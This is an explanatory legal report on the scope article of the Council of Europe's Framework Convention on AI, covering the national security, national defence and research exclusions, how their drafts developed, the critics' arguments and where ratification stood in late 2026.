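# The national security and defence exclusions in the Council of Europe AI Convention

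## The treaty, its scope article and where ratification stands

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (treaty no. 225, "the Convention") is the first binding international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). Its full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law", and it aims to keep everything people do with an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with all three. Article 3, which sets the Convention's scope, lets governments leave out national security activities, excludes national defence altogether, exempts most research on unreleased systems, and lets each government choose how to deal with private companies. Governments adopted the text in May 2024, but as of early December 2026 it is still not in force.

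### Who wrote it

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union (EU), though all 27 EU countries belong to both. It is also separate from the Council of the European Union, the EU body in which national ministers meet, whose role in ratification is described below. The Council of Europe's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 (ECHR), which binds every member and is enforced by a court in Strasbourg. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers, makes decisions for the organisation as a whole.

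In 2019, a temporary committee began examining whether an AI treaty was feasible. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the Convention from 2022 to 2024. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024), the official commentary on the Convention, describes who took part in the negotiations. It is an aid to reading the Convention but not an authoritative interpretation. The participants were the 46 member states, the EU, 11 non-member states (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See) and 68 representatives of civil society and industry, including Human Rights Watch and the International Chamber of Commerce.

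Only the member states had a vote, one each, according to the committee rules in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. Non-member states probably had more influence than this suggests, because the Council of Europe wanted countries on several continents to join the treaty, and a government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it.

The CAI met ten times. The wording of Article 3 changed between the committee's drafts, so the later sections compare them clause by clause.

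| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | First draft, restricted to the negotiators |
| January 2023 | Revised draft by the CAI's chair, which the committee made public in February |
| July 2023 | Working draft following the first reading, with provisional agreements and new proposals from the chair |
| December 2023 | Draft following the second reading, with alternative options on disputed points |
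| March 2024 | Final text from the CAI's tenth meeting |
| 17 May 2024 | Adoption by the Committee of Ministers |

### What a framework convention does

The UN Economic Commission for Europe defines a framework treaty as a binding agreement that sets broad commitments and leaves the details to national law or further instruments. A law-journal note, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), applies this definition to the Convention. The definition fits, since the preamble expressly allows for later instruments on specific issues.

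The Convention places duties on governments, not directly on the companies that build or sell AI systems. Each government has to "adopt or maintain" measures that produce the result the Convention requires. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says that a government may rely on laws it already has, and that administrative measures or guidance can be enough. The measures should also vary with the severity and probability of the harm. Two governments can therefore comply through quite different measures.

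Governments have much less room to opt out of individual articles. States often attach reservations to a treaty, which are formal statements that exclude or modify a provision for the state making them. Article 34 of the Convention permits only one, for federal states whose central government cannot legislate for its regions. A government that wanted its intelligence services left out, or its companies treated separately, could not rely on a reservation at signature, so it had to get the exception into the text. Article 3 sets the Convention's scope.

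### Article 3, paragraph by paragraph

Article 3 of the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature has four paragraphs, and the first has two parts. A "Party" is a state, or the EU, that has ratified the Convention.

- Article 3(1)(a): each Party must apply the Convention to AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf.
- Article 3(1)(b), the private-sector choice: each Party must address the risks from all other private actors, and must specify in a formal declaration whether it will apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to them or take "other appropriate measures".
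- Article 3(2), the national security exclusion: a Party need not apply the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions and processes.
- Article 3(3), the research exclusion: the Convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
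- Article 3(4), the national defence exclusion: matters relating to national defence fall outside the Convention.

Suppose a private company develops a face-recognition system, which compares faces in camera images with stored photographs and returns likely matches. This is an AI system under Article 2, whose definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions. The company might sell it to a police force looking for a burglar, an intelligence service, an army, or a shop that wants to spot known shoplifters. Or the company might still be testing the system and have no customers yet.

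The software can be identical in all five cases, but the starting point in Article 3 differs each time. Police use falls under Article 3(1)(a), as does the company's work if it runs the system for the police. The shop comes under the private-sector choice. The intelligence service would rely on the national security exclusion, the army on the national defence exclusion, and the company's engineers on the research exclusion. None of these three exclusions applies simply because of who is using the software, since Article 3 depends on the activity rather than the customer.

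### What a covered activity owes

The Convention plainly applies when a police system matches a passer-by to a wanted man's photograph and officers stop the wrong person.

That person would look first at Article 14, on remedies. The government must have measures to ensure that relevant information is documented about any AI system that could significantly affect human rights, and about its use. The information must go to the bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the people affected. It must be enough for those people to contest a decision based substantially on the system and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

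Article 15 adds procedural safeguards wherever a system significantly affects human rights. It also requires governments to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people interacting with an AI system know they are not dealing with a human. This duty suits chatbots better than cameras, because it is doubtful whether someone walking through a station "interacts" with the software scanning the crowd.

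The duties in Article 16 apply before anyone has stopped the wrong person. The government must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must apply them repeatedly over the system's life. These measures include monitoring, written records of risks and impacts and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes. For face recognition, one would expect such testing to show whether false matches affect some groups more than others. Under Article 16(4), each Party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it does not have to impose one.

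The Convention also imposes more general duties. Chapter II requires measures to keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations and to protect democratic processes. Chapter III sets out principles, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Chapter VI covers implementation, including non-discrimination, the needs of children and people with disabilities, and public consultation.

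Article 26, in Chapter VII, requires each Party to set up or designate at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. The only international oversight body is the Conference of the Parties, which is made up of government representatives and can discuss problems and make recommendations. Each Party must report to it within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done under Article 3(1)(a) and (b). The Convention creates no court, and Parties settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

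Much of this wording is qualified. Article 14 applies only "to the extent remedies are required" by a Party's existing international obligations, and the Explanatory Report states that no provision is intended to create new human rights. An exclusion therefore does not take any existing right from the wrongly stopped person, who can still invoke the ECHR in a Council of Europe member state. But the Convention's requirements for records, information and prior risk assessment no longer apply. Without them, the person may never learn that a machine made the match, which makes the system's use hard to challenge.

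### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

Signing a treaty shows an intention to join it but does not impose its duties; ratification is the formal consent to be bound. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026. Fifteen were Council of Europe members outside the EU: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Five were non-members (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the last was the EU. The database listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

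That count was out of date within a week. *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the Council of Europe's monthly log of treaty actions, records that Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the Convention on 28 October 2026. The November log, as it stood on the 26th, listed no further signatures or ratifications. The total is therefore two ratifications, one of them by a member state.

The American signature is the hardest to interpret. When the United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden, the US State Department (2024) praised the Convention as a shared baseline for governments to use AI in ways that respect rights. The Trump administration has since announced that the country is leaving dozens of international organisations and agreements (The Record, *US announces withdrawal from dozens of international treaties*). The Dutch database still listed the American signature in October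 2026. The State Department's 2024 remarks appear to be the last official American statement on it, and nothing suggests that ratification is near.

Some websites wrongly list the Convention as already in force. An update dated August 2025 to Werner's (2024) article *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified. In the Dutch record, the United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France does not appear. A year after the Convention opened for signature, and a month after the update's stated date, Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories and noted that the Convention still needed its ratifications. The first came eight months later.

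Article 30(3) requires ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that condition was met. If it were met on 15 December 2026, the three months would end on 15 March 2027 and the Convention would take effect on 1 April. Until the Convention enters into force, its duties do not apply even to the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

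The EU counts towards the five signatories that must ratify, but not towards the three that must be Council of Europe member states. Bosnia and Herzegovina counts towards both. Three more ratifications are therefore needed, at least two of them from member states. The third could come from any signatory, including Canada or Japan.

Most members of the Council of Europe cannot ratify the Convention for now because they belong to the EU. The Convention's own terms would let France or Germany sign, but EU law prevents it. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), in which the Council of the European Union approved the EU's ratification, states that the Convention overlaps so heavily with the EU's AI Act of 2024 that the Union has exclusive power to join. "Only the Union", it says, should become a party. Of the 46 members, 19 are outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco,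 Serbia and Turkey have not. All three of the required member-state ratifications must come from these 19 countries, and so far one has.

The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each of its countries. If it cannot get them, under the same decision the European Commission, the EU's executive, should propose letting the 27 countries join alongside the Union. This is unlikely to speed up entry into force, because the Conference settles its voting rules by consensus within twelve months after the Convention enters into force. By the time the EU knows whether it has its 27 votes, the Convention will in all likelihood already have its first five ratifications, without France, Germany or any other EU country.

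## National security: what a government may leave out

The first draft of the Convention contained no national security exclusion. It listed security as one of several reasons for limiting a few procedural rights, and any limit had to be necessary and proportionate. Less than two years later, the negotiators agreed on Article 3(2), which lets a Party leave its national security activities out of the Convention.

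### How a limit became an exclusion

The CAI's chair wrote the opening draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Article 7 of that draft gave people affected by an AI system procedural rights, including notice that a system had played a part in a decision, an explanation, and human review. Article 8 let a government restrict those rights by law "where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society", for national security and several other purposes. The purposes match those in Article 8 of the ECHR, on private life.

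The other duties in the draft had no security exception, so they would have bound an intelligence service in the same way as a police force, except in matters of national defence. This could have been decisive for the face-recognition system, because Article 14 of the draft listed practices that governments would have to ban, and the first, on its natural reading, was public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people. The security ground in Article 8 did not apply to that ban.

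In January 2023 the chair replaced the list of purposes with "a legitimate public interest" in Article 21 of the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). This ground was broader, but restrictions still had to be necessary and proportionate and affected only procedural rights, as before.

The scope article in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) contained no security clause either. The chair had moved the subject to the opening of Chapter III, which sets out principles such as transparency and privacy. This proposal, which the committee had not yet discussed, would have let governments make exceptions to these principles for national security, defence and other purposes, but only where their domestic law and international obligations already permitted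 them. It had no necessity test of its own, and the exceptions would not have applied to the chapters on remedies and risk assessment.

Civil society groups had expected worse. Three days before the date of the July draft, eleven organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the consumer association BEUC, issued a joint statement, *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023). They warned that the CAI was considering limits on scope that went against its mandate, and asked it not to exempt AI systems for national defence or national security. They also objected that the negotiating states had shut observers out of the drafting group.

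It is hard to establish who wanted the exclusion because, as Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the drafting group worked confidentially and the public documents from the full meetings do not reveal the states' positions. According to Babická and Giacomin (2024), in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, one participant, the European Commission, lobbied for an explicit exclusion of systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, to match the EU's AI Act.

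The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the four wordings that negotiators were considering by December 2023. The last row of the table gives the final text for comparison.

| Wording | What a Party may do | Activities concerned | Compliance with international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Not apply the Convention | Protecting "essential" national security interests, including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence | "If" they comply and respect democratic institutions and processes |
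| Option A2 | Not apply the Convention | Seeking to protect an "essential" interest; the mention of intelligence work is in brackets, as not yet agreed | "If" they comply |
| Option B | Take the measures "it determines are necessary" | Protecting national security interests | "Consistent with" its obligations |
| Option C | Restrict provisions of the Convention | Those "necessary to protect essential national security interests" | "If" they comply |
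| Final Article 3(2) | Not apply the Convention | Those "related to the protection of" national security interests | "With the understanding that" they comply and respect democratic institutions and processes |

Option C was the strictest, because the activity itself had to be necessary. Option B also mentioned necessity but let each government judge it. The final clause has the structure of option A without most of its limits. Dropping the reference to intelligence work probably changes little, since it was only an example and intelligence services remain the obvious users of the clause. Dropping "essential" matters more, because a minor security interest is now enough. "Related to" is also looser than "to protect" and can cover supporting work such as buying, training and testing a system.

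The negotiators settled this wording between December and March. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers sent the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, for an opinion. The clause in that draft differs from the final English version by a single "the". Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Assembly's rapporteur on the treaty, had attended several of the CAI's full meetings. She recalls in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the drafting group reached some of the final compromises, particularly those on scope, too late for the full committee to debate them meaningfully.

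### From "if" to "with the understanding that"

Suppose an intelligence service runs face recognition on every passenger in a railway station without any legal basis. Under options A, A2 and C, the service would not meet the condition that follows "if", so the exclusion would not apply. The government would be breaching human rights law and would also have to meet the Convention's duties on records and risk assessment.

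The Council of Europe's final text can be read in two ways. Lawful conduct may still be a condition of the exclusion, so that a government loses the exclusion when its service breaks the law. Or the treaty may only assume lawful conduct, so that the station operation stays outside the Convention even though it violates other treaties. The French version, "étant entendu que", is equally ambiguous.

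Paragraph 32 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report does not expressly make lawfulness a condition of the exclusion, although it states that national security activities "must nevertheless" be consistent with applicable international law. Activities that interfere with human rights need a basis in law, must respect the essence of the right and, where the Party's existing obligations require it, must be necessary and proportionate. The paragraph bases these requirements on the fact that human rights treaties already cover national security, and it attaches no consequence under the Convention to a breach. It also uses the words "only if and insofar" to confine the exclusion to activities that relate to national security, so the drafters could have written a similar condition about lawfulness.

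The drafting history supports this reading. Stoyanova explains that earlier drafts are a supplementary means of interpretation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Three of the negotiators' four options contained "if", but they dropped it. Lawfulness is therefore more likely an assumption than a condition. A lawyer could still argue that it is a condition, based on the Convention's purpose and its preamble, which opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". Ævarsdóttir was less hopeful, judging that the references to human rights law and democratic institutions do not change the nature of the exemption.

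### How the clause works

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to national security, but it may choose to. It could apply all of the Convention to its intelligence services, or only the duties on testing and risk assessment. A Party must declare its choice for private companies but not for national security, so other governments and the public may never find out what it has chosen there.

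Under paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, the exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity, so it can cover a company working for an intelligence service. The Convention still covers "dual-use" systems, which serve both security and other purposes, to the extent that they are used for the other purposes. It also covers regular law enforcement, including work against "threats to public security", unless national security interests are at stake.

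A police force that uses the face-recognition system to look for a burglar is therefore covered. It is much less clear whether the same force is covered when it scans a station for someone it suspects of planning a bombing, because a bombing is both a crime and a possible threat to national security. The Convention does not define national security or name anyone to decide when it is at stake. Option B would have expressly given each government a say over what was necessary. The final text omits this, but the government will still decide first, and the Convention provides no court to correct its decision.

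The exclusion applies most clearly when an intelligence service uses the software to follow a suspected foreign spy. Engineers' work adapting the software for that service can also fall outside the Convention, though their work on the police version remains covered. The exclusion is harder to apply when the service passes a match to the police, who then stop the wrong person. The stop is police work, but the government may claim that the search that produced the match was a national security activity. The person could then obtain records of the stop but learn nothing about how the software made the match.

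### The case against a blanket exclusion

The fullest argument against the exclusion is CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, from September 2023. CINGO, the Conference of INGOs, represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. It began by arguing that the ECHR already covers national security. The ECHR allows governments to limit certain rights for security, but the limits need a clear basis in law and must be necessary and proportionate. National authorities have some leeway in weighing these interests, called a margin of appreciation, but it is not a blanket exception.

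CINGO offered the negotiators two alternatives. The Convention could leave national security unmentioned, so that national courts would weigh it against human rights in each case. Or it could name national security as a ground for restricting the rights in the Convention, subject to the usual tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The second proposal resembled the chair's first draft but applied to more than procedural rights. Seven other observers in the CAI endorsed CINGO's position, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which represented CINGO there.

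After the negotiations had ended, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe tried to restore a necessity test. In April 2024 its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) proposed replacing Article 3(2) with a clause based on option C. The clause would have let a Party restrict provisions of the Convention if its activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence and complied with international law. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with the negotiators' wording intact. ECNL was still objecting to the exclusion that July in *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024).

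The most obvious defence of the exclusion is secrecy, since an intelligence service cannot tell a suspected spy that a camera has recognised him. This justifies withholding information from the target, but it does not explain why the service should be free of any duty under the Convention to test the software for false matches or to keep records for an authorised inspector. The Convention's duty to inform affected people already leaves room for secrecy without a separate exclusion, because it applies only "where appropriate and applicable".

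### What human rights law still requires

A better reply from governments is that the Convention creates no new rights and human rights law continues to apply. Article 21 expressly preserves rights that people have under other laws and treaties. But CINGO argued from the same premise that the Convention needed no wider exception, because it merely adapts existing rights to AI and those rights already allow for national security.

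The reply is strong for members of the Council of Europe. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined the bulk interception of communications by British intelligence. The Court accepted that a state may intercept in bulk to protect national security, but required safeguards, including independent authorisation at the start, supervision during the operation and independent review afterwards. It found that the British system violated the right to private life, partly because a minister rather than an independent body authorised the warrants. The requirement of independent authorisation goes further than anything the AI Convention says about authorisation.

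But the court acts only after someone complains, and people rarely know that an intelligence service has watched them. The applicants in *Big Brother Watch* went to court after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the programmes in 2013. The final judgment came almost eight years later. The court's approach to security is also hard to predict. Babická and Giacomin point out that it has given governments wide leeway in some security cases and little in others.

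*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) shows how a duty to keep records could help. In this ordinary policing case, Moscow police used face recognition to identify a peaceful lone protester and then to find and arrest him in the metro. The court found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. The protester had great difficulty proving that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it, and the judges had to infer it from the circumstances. Article 14 of the AI Convention addresses this problem by requiring documentation, but a Party can set it aside for national security activities.

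The same is true of repeated risk assessment and testing before first use. A court applying human rights law may ask for something similar in a particular case, but that law does not impose these duties on AI systems in advance.

International review is also weaker. Article 24 of the Convention requires Parties to report to the Conference of the Parties only on Article 3(1), so governments don't have to report on their use of Article 3(2). The Conference may still discuss that clause, but it would lack regular information from governments.

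The reply is much weaker outside Europe, as CINGO warned in 2023. The ECHR does not bind the five states outside the Council of Europe that have signed the Convention: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. All five are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty that protects privacy among other rights, but no court enforces it. Uruguay is also subject to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. In the other four, someone whom an intelligence service wrongly identifies can get a binding judgment only from national courts.

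### Two other models

The Council of Europe had already included national security in a treaty open to countries outside Europe, and Ævarsdóttir cited that treaty as an argument against the exclusion. Convention 108+, the 1981 data protection convention as modernised by a 2018 protocol, applies to data processing for national security purposes but allows exceptions. Under Article 11, these exceptions must have a basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

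Article 11 also specifies the duties to which a government may make exceptions. A government may, for instance, limit people's right to learn what data an intelligence service holds on them, but it may not waive the duty to examine the likely effect on people's rights before processing begins. For national security and defence, it may also remove some powers of the data protection authority, provided that domestic law still subjects the processing to independent and effective review. An intelligence service using face recognition could thus keep its targets secret, but would still have to assess the system beforehand and undergo independent review. The AI Convention could have followed this model, and the chair's July 2023 draft partly followed it by including a similar list of grounds for exceptions.

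The EU's AI Act also excludes national security, as Article 3(2) of the Convention allows a Party to do, but its exclusion is narrower. It covers only systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a face-recognition system to both a police force and an intelligence service, the system is not exclusively for national security, and the company has to comply with the Act. The intelligence service's own use remains outside the Act, so the word "exclusively" does not protect the people the service is watching.

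### The EU's silence in the Conference of the Parties

The Council of the European Union approved ratification in April 2026. Recital 4 of its decision, part of the introductory reasoning, describes national security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention", although Article 3(2) only permits a Party to leave them out. The recital adds that national security is the sole responsibility of each EU country under the EU treaties. It therefore states that the European Commission, which will represent the EU in the Conference of the Parties, should "refrain from discussing or taking any position on" such activities there.

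Article 3(2) lets each Party choose whether to apply the Convention to its national security activities. For the 27 EU countries, the Party is the EU, which has no power over its members' national security. The member countries have that power, but they cannot join the Convention separately under the current arrangement. Nobody can therefore use the Convention to apply its duties to the French or German intelligence services. France and Germany could impose equivalent duties through national law, and the ECHR binds them both.

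The EU intends to stay out of the Conference's discussion of where policing ends and national security begins. This is a loss for the Conference too, as it is the only international body that could develop a shared understanding of that boundary. Each EU country may send a representative to the meetings, but only as part of the EU's delegation. This could change if the EU fails to get the 27 votes it wants and its members join alongside it. Each member would then be a Party with its own national security interests, and could arguably make its own choice under Article 3(2).

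## National defence and research: two further exclusions

Article 3(4) of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* excludes matters relating to national defence, so a Party cannot bring its army under the Convention even if it wants to. A government could still make its army test AI systems and keep records, since Article 22 allows wider protection than the Convention requires. But those duties would exist only in national law, and the other Parties would have no say in them.

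The security clause mentions international law and democratic institutions, but the defence clause mentions neither. Only paragraph 36 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report notes that the defence exemption does not take military AI outside international law. The omission probably has no legal effect, because Article 21 also preserves existing rights in the defence context.

### Wording from 1949

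The Council of Europe's draft of December 2023 contained only one proposal on defence, which was to exclude AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". This wording came from the first draft, and the chair had kept it almost unchanged in the revised draft. The final text instead borrows from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute (1949), its founding treaty, which puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the organisation's scope.

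The new wording looks wider because a "matter" can be anything connected with defence, such as a purchasing plan, while the drafts depended on what a system was used for. But the old wording went further in one respect, because it excluded the design and development of systems "used for" defence. If an army and a police force bought the same face-recognition software, its developer could have argued that the software was used for defence and that the design work was therefore exempt for both customers. Under the final text, selling the software to the police is not a defence matter, even if the army has also bought it.

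The history of the 1949 clause could also narrow its meaning. According to Forde (2021), in *Council of Europe at 72*, its drafters wanted to divide the work among the new post-war organisations, leave military power with the new alliances and reassure neutral states that did not want to join NATO. When Winston Churchill called for a European army in the Council of Europe's assembly in 1950, the Committee of Ministers replied that decisions on national defence were outside the Council's scope. The Council still largely avoids discussing military spending, weapons and alliances, but it does address human rights in wartime. In 1999, for example, the Secretary General used his powers under the ECHR to make inquiries about Chechnya. An attempt to revise the clause failed in 1993, though Forde thinks practice has made revision unnecessary and considers the clause's legitimate reach "exceptionally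 narrow".

If "national defence" has the same narrow meaning in Article 3(4) as in the Council of Europe's Statute, the exclusion covers decisions about weapons and alliances but not everything soldiers do to people. This reading can be argued for, but few governments are likely to accept it. The Statute limits what the Council of Europe may deal with, while Article 3(4) limits states' obligations, and paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report refers broadly to AI activities "relating to national defence".

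### Whether the Statute required the exclusion

The Explanatory Report records only that the drafters "decided to use language taken from" the Statute. It does not state that the Statute left them no alternative by barring a Council of Europe committee from writing rules on national defence.

The Council of Europe's own treaties are the best evidence against the argument. Its members signed the ECHR a year after the Statute. Article 15 of the ECHR lets a state suspend some of its duties in wartime, but not the right to life, "except in respect of deaths resulting from lawful acts of war". This provision would be pointless if the treaty did not apply to armies.

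The European Court of Human Rights has applied the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) to military operations many times. In *Isayeva v. Russia* (2005), the court held Russia responsible for civilian deaths after its air force dropped heavy bombs on a Chechen village. In *Al-Skeini and Others v. United Kingdom* (2011), it found that Britain had not properly investigated the deaths of Iraqi civilians during British operations in Basra. The court has been less consistent about active fighting between states. In 2021 it ruled that Russia's attacks during the five-day war with Georgia fell largely outside the ECHR, but in 2025 it held Russia responsible for attacks in Ukraine. Convention 108+ also covers personal data processed for defence, with limited exceptions.

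Korff (2022) relied on this record in *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, written for ECNL. He had seen the restricted first draft, and argued that treating the exclusion as a requirement of the Statute would mean a "fundamental retreat" of European treaty law from military activities. This overstates the damage, because the ECHR still binds armies. But Korff is right that the Statute does not require the exclusion. A treaty with general duties and no mention of defence would have applied to armies much as the ECHR does.

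The negotiators excluded everything related to defence. Governments could argue that the AI Convention comes closer to weapons policy than the ECHR, which does not regulate military technology, because the Convention requires them to test systems and to consider banning some uses. That might justify an exception for weapons, but not necessarily one for all of defence.

### What critics wanted from armies

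In August 2023, Fanucci and Connolly's *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* set out the objections of ECNL and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons. It pointed out that much military AI has nothing to do with weapons. Armed forces can use it to sort job applications, train personnel or map terrain, and Ukraine's defence ministry has used Clearview AI's face recognition to identify Russians. Most of these tools also have civilian uses, and even when they don't kill anyone, they can violate people's privacy or discriminate against them.

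Fanucci and Connolly accepted that each state could still regulate its own forces, but doubted that separate national rules would work, since defence policies are interconnected and have effects abroad. They asked for minimum standards that would apply everywhere, including human rights impact assessments before a system is deployed and throughout its use.

Their recruitment example is the most persuasive. The need to keep targets secret is no reason for an army not to check whether its hiring software rejects women. Their example of Pegasus, spyware that governments used against journalists and dissidents, is less relevant here because its typical users are intelligence and police agencies. EUROMIL, which represents soldiers' associations and trade unions, also signed AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024) against blanket exemptions. Soldiers have their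 own interest in this because some of the software is used to assess them.

Suppose an army installs the face-recognition system at the gate of a base. The software wrongly matches a delivery driver with a suspected saboteur, and soldiers detain her. This is a defence matter on the ordinary meaning of the words, so the Convention gives her no claim to the information that Article 14 would require if police had stopped her.

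The answer is less clear if the government sends soldiers to patrol a railway station using the same software. Protecting passengers from crime is police work, even when soldiers do it. But the Explanatory Report explains how to treat dual-use systems and law enforcement only under the national security clause, not under the defence clause. The government could therefore more easily call the patrol a defence matter.

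### The law that applies to military AI

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever technology they use. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires its parties to review whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be lawful. The United States and Israel are not parties. Software that selects targets by their faces would need such a review, but the same software used at the gate of a base probably would not. Human rights law also applies to its use at the gate, but the Convention's duties on testing and records do not.

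Article 3(4) would exclude AI-assisted targeting from the Convention even for a country that had ratified it. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir maintains in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

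Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its review conference in November 2026 did not open negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. They aim to develop the new rules within two years, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). The opposition also included the United States and Israel, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (CNA, 2026). Because the talks run by consensus, any of the three could block the result.

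Even a successful instrument would cover only weapons, not the hiring software or the camera at the gate. States have also begun to discuss military AI more broadly at the UN. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) recommends that they build on existing AI frameworks, including the Council of Europe's Convention. States could copy the Convention's duties on testing and records, but they would need a new agreement to apply them to armies.

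### How research left the treaty

The Convention's early drafts covered research. Article 5 of the first draft required governments to ensure that "any research, design, development and application" of AI was compatible with the core values of democratic societies. The revised draft of January 2023 had no research exclusion either. It required governments to provide controlled environments where developers could test systems under official supervision.

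By December 2023 the negotiators were considering several approaches, which the table compares with the final text. "Interfere" here is short for "interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

| Wording | Position of research | When the Convention applies after all |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Research and development excluded | The systems "are tested or otherwise used" in ways that could interfere |
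| Option B | Research excluded; "and development" in brackets, as not yet agreed | As in option A or, in a competing wording, the systems are "designed, developed, used or decommissioned" in ways that could interfere |
| Alternative to option B | Research expressly included | Always |
| Option C | Included, but the Convention does not "prevent" research that complies with domestic law | Always |
| Final Article 3(3) | Research and development excluded for systems "not yet made available for use" | "Testing or similar activities" could interfere |

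The final clause is closest to option A, but it ends the exclusion when the system becomes available for use, a time limit that none of the December options contained. However, the negotiators dropped the wording in option B under which harmful design or development alone would have brought research back into scope.

### Applying Article 3(3)

The exclusion covers only research and development, and the Convention defines neither. In the Explanatory Report's list of typical stages in a system's life, planning, data collection, model building and testing come before supply. All four can be research and development. Article 3(3) is not limited to universities, so a company's commercial work can also qualify.

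The system must also not yet be available for use. A company that has already sold its face-recognition software to a police force cannot rely on the exclusion for further work on that version. It could probably rely on it for an unreleased new version, though it is hard to say when an update becomes a new system.

Finally, the exclusion does not apply if testing has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, even if it causes no actual harm. If the engineers test the software on consenting volunteers in a laboratory, their work will normally stay outside the Convention. If they test it with a camera in a shopping street, they process the faces of people who have not agreed to take part. That could interfere with privacy, so the exclusion does not apply even though the system has no customers. If the company runs the trial for the police, the government must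 apply the Convention in full. If the company runs it for itself, its duties depend on how the government has chosen to deal with private companies under the Convention.

The exception for testing leaves a gap earlier in development. Suppose the company trains its software on millions of photographs that it has copied from social media. This can affect far more people than a street trial, but collecting data is not obviously an activity "similar" to testing. The Convention would probably not apply until the software is released, although data protection law may prohibit collecting the photographs.

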